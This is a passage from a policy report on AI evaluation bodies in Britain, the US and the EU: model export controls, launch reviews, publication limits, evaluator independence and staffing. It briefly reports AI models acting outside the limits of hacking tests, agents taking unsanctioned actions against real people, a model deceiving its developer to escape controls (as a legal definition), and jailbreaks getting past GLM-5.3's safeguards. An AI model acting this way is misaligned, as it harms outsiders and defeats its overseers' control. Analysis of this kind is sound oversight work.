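The restrictions also ended informally. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, while Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on reopening access. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but said nothing about Fable 5. Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*,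 he cited an evaluation by Kessler's bureau of "diversion risks", the chance that a product reaches people who shouldn't have it. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

### The delay and release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one led by the National Cyber Director and the other responsible for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. By then, OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

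Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke with Lutnick on 24 June. Axios' source said Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model, while Tom's Hardware reported that Lutnick had warned Altman not to release it publicly without prior approval. OpenAI agreed to start with 20 partners, and Altman told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026).

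CAISI had a clearer role this time. It ran additional tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch, which followed two days later. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that the company alone decides the timing and scope of a release.

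| | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the restriction | Export-control letter, after release | Request from two White House offices, before release |
| Who tested | Apparently CAISI, days before the letter | CAISI, with OpenAI's experts on hand |
| Who took part in the talks | Anthropic, CAISI's head, and White House, Treasury and Commerce officials | OpenAI, CAISI, the Commerce Secretary and White House offices |
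| Who decided | Lutnick signed the letter; Wiles, Bessent and others shaped the outcome | OpenAI alone, according to the White House; the administration, according to Axios' source |
| How it ended | Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June | OpenAI launched the model on 9 July |

The White House is right that the June order doesn't forbid anyone from launching a model. But OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's products with one letter, so it had strong reasons to treat the request as an instruction. If the law had required permission, OpenAI could at least have asked what test the model had to pass.

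### The unpublished framework

The framework that the June order called for was ready by its August deadline, but the White House chose not to publish it. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. At a meeting in early August, officials showed companies the final version but didn't let them photograph it.

According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the 30-day review, developers are to store the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit their own employees' access. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release. Doing so avoids the problem UK AISI had with Mythos Preview, when a newer version outperformed the one it had already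 tested.

Various officials, rather than a single agency, review each model, so a company may not know whose objection counts. In September sources told Axios that it was still unclear who would have access to the models. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". Companies outside the meeting knew even less about the process, and Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that they might not volunteer for it as a result.

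OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made further voluntary commitments at the White House on 29 September, when they signed an accord on super intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the commitments concern internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make them legally binding.

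The centre's own route to the White House has since become more direct. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This might get findings to decision-makers sooner, but it also raises questions about the centre's independence.

### What the bills in Congress would change

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the American centre and its responsibilities into law and slightly increase its funding. It would also commission a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and whether to give it more authority. The House Science Committee worked through the bill and its amendments in the last week of June 2026. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that under the bill the centre could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better,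 and a little bit more".

The draft Great American AI Act, written by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, goes further. It would take the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and put it in charge of licensing private organisations that audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, but they wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

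Neither was law in July 2026, and Obernolte and Trahan had not formally introduced theirs. Most Democrats did not support the draft because it would temporarily override certain state AI laws, so Obernolte and Trahan were trying to pass parts of it separately. Any bill that hasn't become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again. Another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service.

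A statute could still protect the centre's mission, even if it gave the centre no power over companies. In 2025 the Commerce Secretary renamed the centre and rewrote its mission by announcement, which would have been much harder if Congress had set out its duties. Some legislators have also discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, State or War, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting business can conflict with warning about a product. A department with more influence over security decisions might get the centre's findings heard, but it would probably also classify more of them.

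### Reports to state offices in California and New York

State laws require AI companies to report some incidents and risks to a public office. Under California's SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and large developers must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

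California's Office of Emergency Services coordinates the state's response to earthquakes, wildfires and similar disasters. It also houses the state's cybersecurity centre, whose staff could probably understand a report about a hacking incident. But SB 53 doesn't give the office a team to evaluate models or the right to test them. If a developer reported that its model posed little risk, the office would have to accept that assessment or find outside help.

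New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department has years of experience in checking banks' cybersecurity and is used to questioning companies closely, which makes it a more promising place for the office than an emergency agency. But experience with banks is poor preparation for judging whether evaluators gave a model enough tokens, so the office's ability to check the reports will depend on whom it hires.

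The definitions may also exclude important events. California's definition covers a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, and Axios reported that state laws don't cover what happened there. A government evaluator would surely want to know about such an incident, since it is good evidence of what the same model might do next time.

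### What voluntary access gains and loses

Supporters of voluntary access argue that companies share more, and sooner, when they don't expect a regulator to use the results against them. The experience of both evaluation bodies supports this. Developers give UK AISI and the American centre models without safeguards, sometimes days before launch, and fix many of the flaws that the testers find. Voluntary access also doesn't require a lawyer to draft a decision specifying the model's speed. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman said after GPT-5.6 came out that OpenAI had made "many changes" following a "collaborative back and forth", and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive".

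Altman's praise deserves little weight, because his product had just spent two weeks waiting for the government and he had every reason to be polite. Kessler told the House hearing that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the June order's voluntary pathway. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". American cooperation since June is therefore weak evidence of what companies would do if they were really free to refuse.

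Britain is a better test, because UK AISI has no comparable threat behind it. Its record suggests that voluntary access works well for flaws a company can repair before launch, because both sides want the repair and it costs the company little. A company has less reason to act on a finding that a model is too dangerous to launch on schedule, because it would lose sales while its competitors carried on. UK AISI agreed with OpenAI that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the "Critical" level, and OpenAI launched it in the same month as the tests. OpenAI may have been right that its safeguards were good enough, but the decision was OpenAI's alone and would have been even if the institute had disagreed.

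Voluntary arrangements also leave gaps in coverage, as the Congressional Research Service warns. A major developer might decline to take part. The government might define the covered models too narrowly or finish its review before finding the danger. The companies most willing to submit a model are probably not the ones that most need checking.

The lack of a statute does not reliably protect companies either. Anthropic lost access to its two best models for 19 days under a letter it considered vague, with no published standard to meet. The company responded by arguing that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, similarly criticized making policy by private letter.

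A government could keep testing voluntary and still require the minister who receives a serious finding to answer it in writing by a fixed date. This requirement would make findings harder to ignore, and developers would lose no confidentiality if the answer went to a legislative committee in private. It would not have stopped Lutnick's letter, but it would have required somebody to explain how the letter followed from CAISI's tests.

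## Who controls the evaluators and what they may publish

Requiring ministers to answer serious findings would achieve little if someone could stop evaluators from making them. Whoever controls an evaluation body's budget, the choice of its head, its permission to publish or its access to models can weaken its work before a report reaches a minister.

| | London (UK AISI) | Washington (CAISSI) | Brussels (AI Office) |
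|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Ministers and the Treasury, from money that Parliament votes | Congress, plus a loan from a federal technology fund | The European Parliament and member states set the EU budget; the Commission divides its share |
| Head | The government | The Commerce Secretary on paper, with the White House able to overrule | The Commission |
| Permission to publish | The institute in practice, though ministers could overrule it | White House officials since June 2026 | The Commission, within the AI Act's confidentiality rules |
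| Access to closed models | Developers | Developers, who know the Commerce Department can restrict their exports | The Commission, by legal right |

Congress keeps the American centre small. Transformer put its 2026 funding at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year, $10 million loan. Members of the House Science Committee wanted to authorise closer to $100 million, but a procedural rule capped the figure at $20 million. UK AISI has almost six times the centre's funding, by Transformer's count. The Associated Press left out the loan and put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Both comparisons imply that UK AISI's budget is between $80 million and $90 million a year.

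A small budget limits what evaluators find even if no one gives an order, because a team that can't afford to test every model has to skip some. Budgets usually change only once a year, but a government can replace a director much faster.

### The American centre from April to November 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, then called CAISI, but Burns lasted only four days. International Business Times' *Another AI Leader In The Trump Admin Has Quit* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the White House pushed Burns out. Some senior advisers had not known about the appointment and worried about Burns's close ties to an AI company. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a Commerce Department official gave a milder account, thanking Burns for being willing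 to serve and saying the department had decided to go in another direction.

The advisers were reasonably concerned because Burns would have been in charge of testing a former employer's models. The centre could have addressed this concern by keeping Burns out of Anthropic's evaluations. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and Transformer attributes the removal partly to hostility towards the company. Whatever the motive, the next director knew the White House could end the job within a week.

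That director was Chris Fall. At about the same time, Lutnick reportedly invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information for this.

In early May, CAISI seemed to be gaining importance. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described its new testing agreements as part of a sharp change from the White House's earlier policy of innovation without guardrails. On 9 June, however, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Cairncross had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the administration carried out the President's 2 June executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs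 AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* said the instruction came amid concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results within the government. Some officials complained that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd, the order also lets the director of the NSA decide when the government should share results of the new classified tests with developers and researchers. A company could therefore submit its model for testing and not receive the full results.

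On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios that Fall was resigning after three months. International Business Times found no stated reason, so the resignation by itself is weak evidence of political pressure. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head and was still doing both jobs in November.

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre, by then called CAISSI, to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. By 8 November two former officials had told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. An informal arrangement is harder for Congress to examine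 because there may be no document setting out who can give the centre orders.

### What the centre stopped publishing

NIST lists several publications from the months after the June instruction, so the same Associated Press story's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad.

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Chinese open-weight model |
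| 23 July | Assessment of Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Chinese model, open-weight soon afterwards |
| 17 September | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | Chinese open-weight model |
| 16 October | Practices for handling incidents in training and evaluation | Guidance for developers and evaluators |
| 24 November | Draft on measuring uplift | Guidance for evaluators |

If the pause ever covered Chinese models, it ended within six weeks. The centre finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it nine days later. It also kept writing guidance, sometimes with the agencies that the June order had put in charge. The NSA and CISA co-wrote October's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), whose ten voluntary practices include notifying the government after an incident and sharing information with the public.

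The list shows no assessment of an American model since June, though the centre still uses American models for comparison. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The text of UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) doesn't name the strongest American models and gives only their average results. On average, they reached step 28.5 of the 32-step mock network, against 17 for Kimi K3. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, they ran their own code on the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. A bank could conclude from these results that the best American models are much more dangerous than Kimi K3, but it couldn't learn from the text which models those are.

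The centre rarely published full reports on American models even before June. In 2024 it and its British counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to AISI. Judging by NIST's list, the o1 report of December 2024 was the last full report on an American model, although the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The instruction therefore probably did more to prevent possible future reports than to end a regular series. It still matters, because the most capable models are American and the centre sometimes tests them before anyone else outside the company can.

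Officials can have good reasons for secrecy. A report on an unreleased model might expose trade secrets or a flaw that the developer has not fixed, and a ranking of models by hacking ability could help a criminal choose one. But the concern about criminals applies even more strongly to the Chinese models that CAISI does write about. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer. CAISI nevertheless published its finding that GLM-5.3 was the open-weight model most capable at hacking.

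American companies' desire for confidentiality and the centre's task of examining foreign AI explain the pattern better than a wish to avoid helping criminals. If that were officials' main concern, they would probably have stopped those reports too. In June, Senator Budd praised the centre's public work on Chinese models because it helps businesses avoid unsafe ones, and similar work on American models could help businesses choose between them.

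UK AISI named GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra when it reported that they had taken over its hardest test network. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the gap between open-weight and closed models had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Americans therefore learned more about the hacking abilities of some American models from the British government than from their own.

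### Does closeness to the president help?

Some critics of the autumn move fear that the White House could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons. They also worry that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry, ABC News reported. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, hopes such institutions will have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued in June that the administration's openness to outside interests and its gutting of agencies undermined trust in its oversight of AI.

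There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. But if the White House changed an unpublished assessment of an American model, outsiders would have nothing to compare it with. The June instruction is better evidence for the critics because it kept findings from the public, whatever the reason.

Supporters of the move reply that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point about prominence, because the centre's tests seem to have had little influence on the restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and an evaluator who reports to the White House is more likely to be present when such decisions are made. In November, however, the centre's allocation was still $10 million a year.

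UK AISI is also close to the head of government, through its department and, as of July, its chief technology officer. It still published a report on its own agents' unsanctioned actions against real people, which must have embarrassed ministers. A body can evidently have political access and still publish uncomfortable findings, at least while ministers tolerate it, but no law would stop a minister from ending the practice.

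In Washington, the officials who would supervise the evaluators also make decisions about models. Cairncross helped order the pause in publication, and his office and Kratsios's asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Under the October plan, the same two people could choose what the centre tests, decide what to do about the results and control what the public learns, although arguments for separating those jobs are much older than AI.

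### Separating assessment from decision

In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. Congress had requested the study amid disputes over whether agencies were distorting the science on cancer-causing chemicals to suit their policies. The report distinguishes risk assessment, which estimates how much harm a hazard could do, from risk management, which weighs possible responses and chooses one based on costs, politics and values as well as facts.

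The case for separating evaluation from regulatory decisions is that every assessment requires assumptions that the data can't settle. Scientists assessing a chemical have to decide how to estimate the effects of low doses in people from those of high doses in rats. Evaluators of AI models have to decide how many tokens to allow, whether to include defenders and how skilled an attacker to imagine. Without falsifying anything, an official who wants to approve a model can get a reassuring result by choosing a low token limit, and one who wants to block it can get an alarming result by choosing a generous limit and a network with no defenders.

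Having the same people estimate a risk and decide whether it is acceptable also makes disagreements harder to resolve. Suppose a minister delays a model and explains only that it was "too dangerous". The developer can't tell whether the minister thinks the model would succeed in nine attacks out of ten, or in only one but finds even that unacceptable. New tests might change the minister's mind in the first case but not in the second. If the evaluators publish their estimate separately, everyone can see whether the disagreement is about the size of the risk or about how much risk to accept.

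The 1983 report's committee did not recommend independent assessment bodies, although the report is sometimes cited in their favour. The committee wanted people to distinguish science from policy in their reasoning, and thought that moving the scientists to another organisation could do harm by cutting them off from the officials who use their work. It recommended that the agency make a written assessment public before deciding, showing which conclusions rest on science and which on policy. By that standard, the American centre's missing reports matter more than its location.

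The committee was right to worry about isolation, because evaluators who never meet decision-makers may carefully answer the wrong question. A minister might have to choose between delaying a release by a month and limiting it to vetted customers. To choose well, the minister would need to know how much defenders could repair in a month and how easily criminals could pose as vetted customers. The minister could learn neither from a report that the model took over a mock network in 12 out of 12 runs. The National Research Council gave this objection more weight in later reports. *Science and Decisions* (2009) advised agencies to identify the options first and then design the assessment to help choose between them.

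The two positions can be reconciled if decision-makers help set the question but can't change the answer. A minister could ask UK AISI in writing whether vetting would stop a particular kind of attacker, and the institute could choose the method, run the test and publish the result by a date fixed in advance. The institute would also need the right to investigate questions that no minister has asked, since a minister who fears an answer can avoid asking the question.

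The EU has tried both separating technical assessment from regulatory decisions and combining them. After the crisis over mad cow disease, it created the European Food Safety Authority in 2002 to assess risks, and left the decisions to the Commission and member states. For AI, it put the technical staff and the enforcement powers together in the Commission. A tester in the Commission's AI Office can ask the colleague drafting an order what evidence the order needs, which should make the tests more relevant. But a company facing a fine can argue that the testers found what the enforcers wanted. The Scientific Panel partly addresses this objection, because its outside experts can raise an alert that the Commission didn't request.

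### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to get technical advice that did not come from the executive branch. Six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, sat on its board and appointed a director for a six-year term. In its reports, OTA analysed the options on subjects such as missile defence and energy but generally left the choice to Congress.

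Republicans won both houses in the 1994 elections, promised to cut Congress's own spending, and closed the Office of Technology Assessment anyway in September 1995. It had cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1% of the legislative branch's budget. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it still legally exists but has no money, staff or director.

Supporters of President Reagan's missile defence programme opposed the office because they disliked its sceptical reports, and some Republicans thought it favoured Democrats. Others complained that Congress had to vote before its big studies arrived. This last complaint supports the objection to isolated evaluators, since legislators are unlikely to defend an office whose advice comes too late to use. AI evaluators can work faster (a run on Zero Energy takes hours or days), but they still need to know when the decision is due.

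OTA's closure also weakens the case for relying on a statute to protect the American centre. OTA had a statute, a balanced board and a director with a fixed term, but Congress still closed it by leaving it out of the annual budget. Multi-year funding would offer more protection, though a later Congress could cancel that too.

### France's nuclear merger

For about two decades, France kept its nuclear safety experts in a public institute, the IRSN, which had about 1,700 staff. A much smaller authority, the ASN, made the regulatory decisions. The IRSN examined reactors' safety files and advised the ASN, which did not have to follow the advice. Because the IRSN published its opinions, outsiders could compare them with the ASN's decisions.

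In early 2023 the French government proposed to merge the nuclear safety regulator with the institute that gave it technical advice. The government was planning new reactors and argued that a single organisation would make reviews smoother and bring scarce skills together. The institute's unions objected that the public would lose an independent source of expertise. The National Assembly rejected the plan that spring, but Parliament passed a new version in 2024, and the merged authority, the ASNR, began work on 1 January 2025. The law requires the ASNR's internal rules to distinguish expert assessment from decision-making.

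Suppose the experts think a reactor needs six repairs and the regulator considers four of them worth the cost. Under the old arrangement, anyone could read about the other two and ask why the operator didn't have to make them. In a merged authority, the experts and regulatory staff might settle on four before anyone writes a final opinion. That could be the right decision, but the public wouldn't know that two other repairs had been considered. Internal rules can prevent this by requiring the experts to sign their final opinion before the discussion starts and the authority to publish it unchanged.

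It is too early to tell whether the merger has made French reactors less safe, especially since accidents are rare and reviews can take years. But it does show that a government can find separation inconvenient when it wants to build quickly, which is also when independent advice is most useful. Governments hoping for economic growth from AI may face the same temptation.

France also merged its experts into a regulator with considerable independence from ministers. The President and the heads of the two houses of Parliament appoint its commissioners to non-renewable six-year terms. The staff of the EU AI Office answer to the Commission, which also promotes AI, and the three American officials would answer to the White House. Neither arrangement gives evaluators the protection that the French experts kept after the merger.

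### Testing by invitation

Protection from ministers would not make UK AISI independent of the companies whose models it tests. An institute that needs access to a company's future models has a reason to soften its reports on current ones. Even without a threat, evaluators can foresee that after a harsh report the company might give them a week less for testing or withhold the version without safeguards. They might then write that a model "showed some ability" when it succeeded reliably.

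ABC News contrasts AI testing with car safety, where the US government crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public. The government buys many of those cars from ordinary dealers, so a manufacturer can't avoid a bad result by refusing to lend one. An AI evaluator can buy an ordinary account, but only after launch, and the model's safeguards would block many of the tests. Open-weight models are closer to cars because evaluators can download them without the developer's cooperation. This may be partly why the American centre has published so much more about Chinese models, aside from the White House's instruction.

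Some evidence suggests that dependence on developers affects what evaluators can do and say. In April 2024 Politico reported that most leading developers had not given the British institute the early access the government had expected after the Bletchley summit. The following month the institute published test results for five models but identified them only by colours, such as Red and Purple. Readers learned that some models answered dangerous questions in chemistry and biology, but not which companies had made them. The institute may have had other reasons for hiding the names, and it has since become much more open.

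UK AISI's record in 2026 is better evidence that it does not soften its findings. It publicly named Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as the models that had acted outside the limits of its July hacking tests. Their developers, two of the most important, kept cooperating afterwards. Anthropic helped to investigate, and in November OpenAI gave the institute a new model with the cyber safeguards off. UK AISI's account of GPT-6 Astra was also more alarming than that of the private testing company Irregular, although the two tested the model on different targets.

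But these cases did not put the institute in direct conflict with a developer over a launch. The institute could hardly have hidden an accident that affected outsiders, and when it concluded that the Astra models had reached the "Critical" level, it was agreeing with OpenAI's own classification. A harder test would come if a company rated its model safe to release and the institute wanted to publish the opposite. No such public disagreement has occurred, and outsiders can't tell whether the two sides have always agreed, whether they settled their differences in private, or whether the institute chose its words to avoid a dispute.

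Companies also depend on the evaluators, which limits how much pressure companies can apply. UK AISI finds flaws that company staff have missed, and a company that stopped inviting it while competitors continued would attract suspicion. OpenAI publicly called for a stronger CAISI the week before the White House paused CAISI's reports, probably both because it values expert testing and because it prefers a voluntary tester to a regulator.

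Because the Commission has a legal right of access to models, it need not fear that a company will stop inviting it to test them. Britain could reduce that fear for UK AISI without new powers if the institute published a list of the models it had asked to test, the date it received each one and whether the safeguards were off. The public could then see if a company cut the testing time from three weeks to three days after a bad report.

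## Hiring technical staff and paying for them

More testing time would help UK AISI only if it had enough skilled people to use it. Government evaluators recruit from the same small group of researchers and engineers as the AI companies. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in autumn 2025 that technical staff at those companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. None of the three governments pays close to that. UK AISI has still hired far more people than the American centre, and more technical specialists than the AI Office seems to have. This is probably because it has more money and fewer rules about whom it can hire and how.

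### Budgets, headcounts and pay

| | UK AISI | US CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | About $80–90 million a year (mid-2026 estimate), plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year (November 2026), or about $15 million with a loan (fiscal year 2026) | €46.5 million in starting funds (2024) |
| All staff | About 250 (August 2025) | About 25 (estimate from the 2026 budget) | More than 125 (autumn 2025) |
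| Technical staff | About 90 (August 2025) | Probably most of the 25 | 36 in the AI safety unit (July 2026) |
| Pay for technical staff | £65,000–£145,000 (2025 advertisements) | $143,913–$169,279 (posts planned for fiscal year 2027) | $55,000–$120,000, lightly taxed (2025 advertisements) |

The two American budget figures differ only because the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counts the loan and the Associated Press story carried by ABC News does not. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology, and covered only fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Fiscal year 2026 ended on 30 September, so the lower figure is probably closer to what the centre has now.

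Sources also differ on the sum requested for fiscal year 2027. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* proposes to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $27 million, but a slide in Gates and Szakal (2026), *NIST Budget Update*, gives the new total as $28 million. The slide's total seems to include all the growth in NIST's AI programme, even the nearly $1 million that only offsets inflation across the programme. Either sum would more than double the centre's budget. But the House of Representatives' draft budget would cut funding for NIST's laboratories from $843.9 million to $725.4 million, so other NIST programmes would have to shrink if the AI centre grew.

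The estimate of 25 staff is based on NIST's accounts. NIST's whole AI programme, which includes the centre, had $56 million and 93 positions in 2026, or about $600,000 per position. At that rate, $15 million would pay for 25 people and $10 million for 17.

Counts of the AI Office's staff differ because they cover different parts of it. The total of more than 125 includes people who promote AI research and adoption. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported 71 people in the two enforcement units in summer 2026. Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* reported 36 in one of them, the AI safety unit, which leaves about 35 in the unit for regulation and compliance. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that these two units needed at least 200 people. With the 40 posts the Commission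 hopes to fill in 2027, they would have about 111.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the extra £120 million for UK AISI without giving a period. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted the sum to $161 million. The institute's budget would grow by roughly 60% if the government spread the money over three years, or nearly triple if it provided it all in one year.

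### Pay scales

All three bodies struggle to compete on pay, the AI Office most of all. UK AISI's highest advertised salary in 2025 was £145,000, or about $195,000, almost exactly the normal ceiling for an American federal employee. An engineer who left a $1 million job for either government would give up about $800,000 a year. Government pay in London and Washington is therefore too similar to explain why UK AISI has so many more technical staff, although government salaries compete with lower private pay in London than in San Francisco.

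UK AISI reaches that figure with what the civil service calls a technical talent allowance. The £145,000 was £68,770 in base salary and £76,230 in allowance, so the allowance more than doubled a senior researcher's pay. Staff can spend the allowance however they like, but it doesn't count towards their pension. AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* promises a pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary. That is about £20,000 a year for this researcher, compared with £42,000 if the full £145,000 counted.

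András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the European Commission's rigid pay scales leave little flexibility to attract people from industry. EU staff pay little tax, so the gap with industry is smaller in take-home pay than in salary. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said the salaries would count as good in almost any other sector in any member state.

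Besides AI companies, governments compete for technical staff with universities and non-profits, which also pay far less than OpenAI. To compete with them, a government can offer benefits other than pay. UK AISI advertises access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power and the freedom to publish. It has hired senior people from the leading companies, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind, who became its chief scientist and has since left that post. Higher pay would still help recruit people who want to do the work but can't afford such a large pay cut.

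### How UK AISI got round the normal hiring process

British law normally requires the civil service to choose people on merit after a fair and open competition. The rule exists to stop ministers and managers from giving jobs to friends. But advertising a post, waiting for applications and comparing candidates takes time. AI companies usually take one week from application to first day at work, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). UK AISI worried that the best candidates would be gone before a normal competition ended, so in 2024 it approached the Commission, which regulates civil service hiring.

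The solution was section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, which lets the Commission exempt appointments from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it or if the appointment is part of a government employment scheme. The science department, which then housed UK AISI, argued that the institute had to start urgent work quickly and needed AI skills that no other part of government had.

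Exemptions were meant to be exceptional, and asking for one for each hire would have slowed the institute down again. The Commission and UK AISI therefore tried "class approvals", under which the Commission sets conditions in advance for a group of appointments. The conditions cover the type of job and how the institute assesses candidates, which must include technical and behavioural interviews. Within those limits, UK AISI could at first hire a small number of people without a competition. The Commission monitored how UK AISI used the approvals and raised the number once it was satisfied with the institute's reporting.

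If a researcher at an AI company tells UK AISI that they are thinking of leaving, the normal rules require the institute to invite them to apply for an advertised post and wait for the closing date. With a class approval, it can start interviewing them that week. The process may still take a while, because UK AISI's standard process for technical jobs includes one or two skills tests and two to four interviews.

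The exemption could bring back the favouritism that open competition is meant to prevent, because AI safety is a small field and many candidates probably know their interviewers. Technical tests reduce this risk, since it is hard to coach a friend through a live coding problem. Publication helps less, because the Commission publishes the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 (director level) and above, which probably leaves out most of the institute's researchers and engineers.

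The Commission considers the pilot a success and has extended the approach to other organisations, which it doesn't name. It doesn't say how many people UK AISI hired this way, how long each appointment took, or whether the recruits did better than those hired through open competition. UK AISI's growth to about 250 people in less than two years suggests its hiring worked, but generous funding and a famous launch may also have helped. The exemptions are meant for fixed periods, which can contribute to departures later.

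### The AI Office's July 2026 call

The AI Office was recruiting for similar skills under much stricter rules. In July 2026 it invited people to express interest in about 40 contract posts for 2027, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). The call covers technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, so only some of the 40 will test models. It describes the technical work well, with separate profiles for people who can secure model weights, study a model's internal workings or forecast AI progress.

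Getting one of these posts takes several steps:

1. The candidate fills in a form by 8 September 2026 and separately registers in the database of EPSO, the EU's personnel selection office.
2. The AI Office stores the forms and searches them whenever a post becomes vacant.
3. It may invite the best matches to an interview or to EPSO's selection test for contract staff, a multiple-choice test on a computer.
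4. A candidate who passes the test still has no guarantee of a job.

Candidates must be EU citizens with a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another. The first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it up to a total of six years. Recruitment depends on the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel it.

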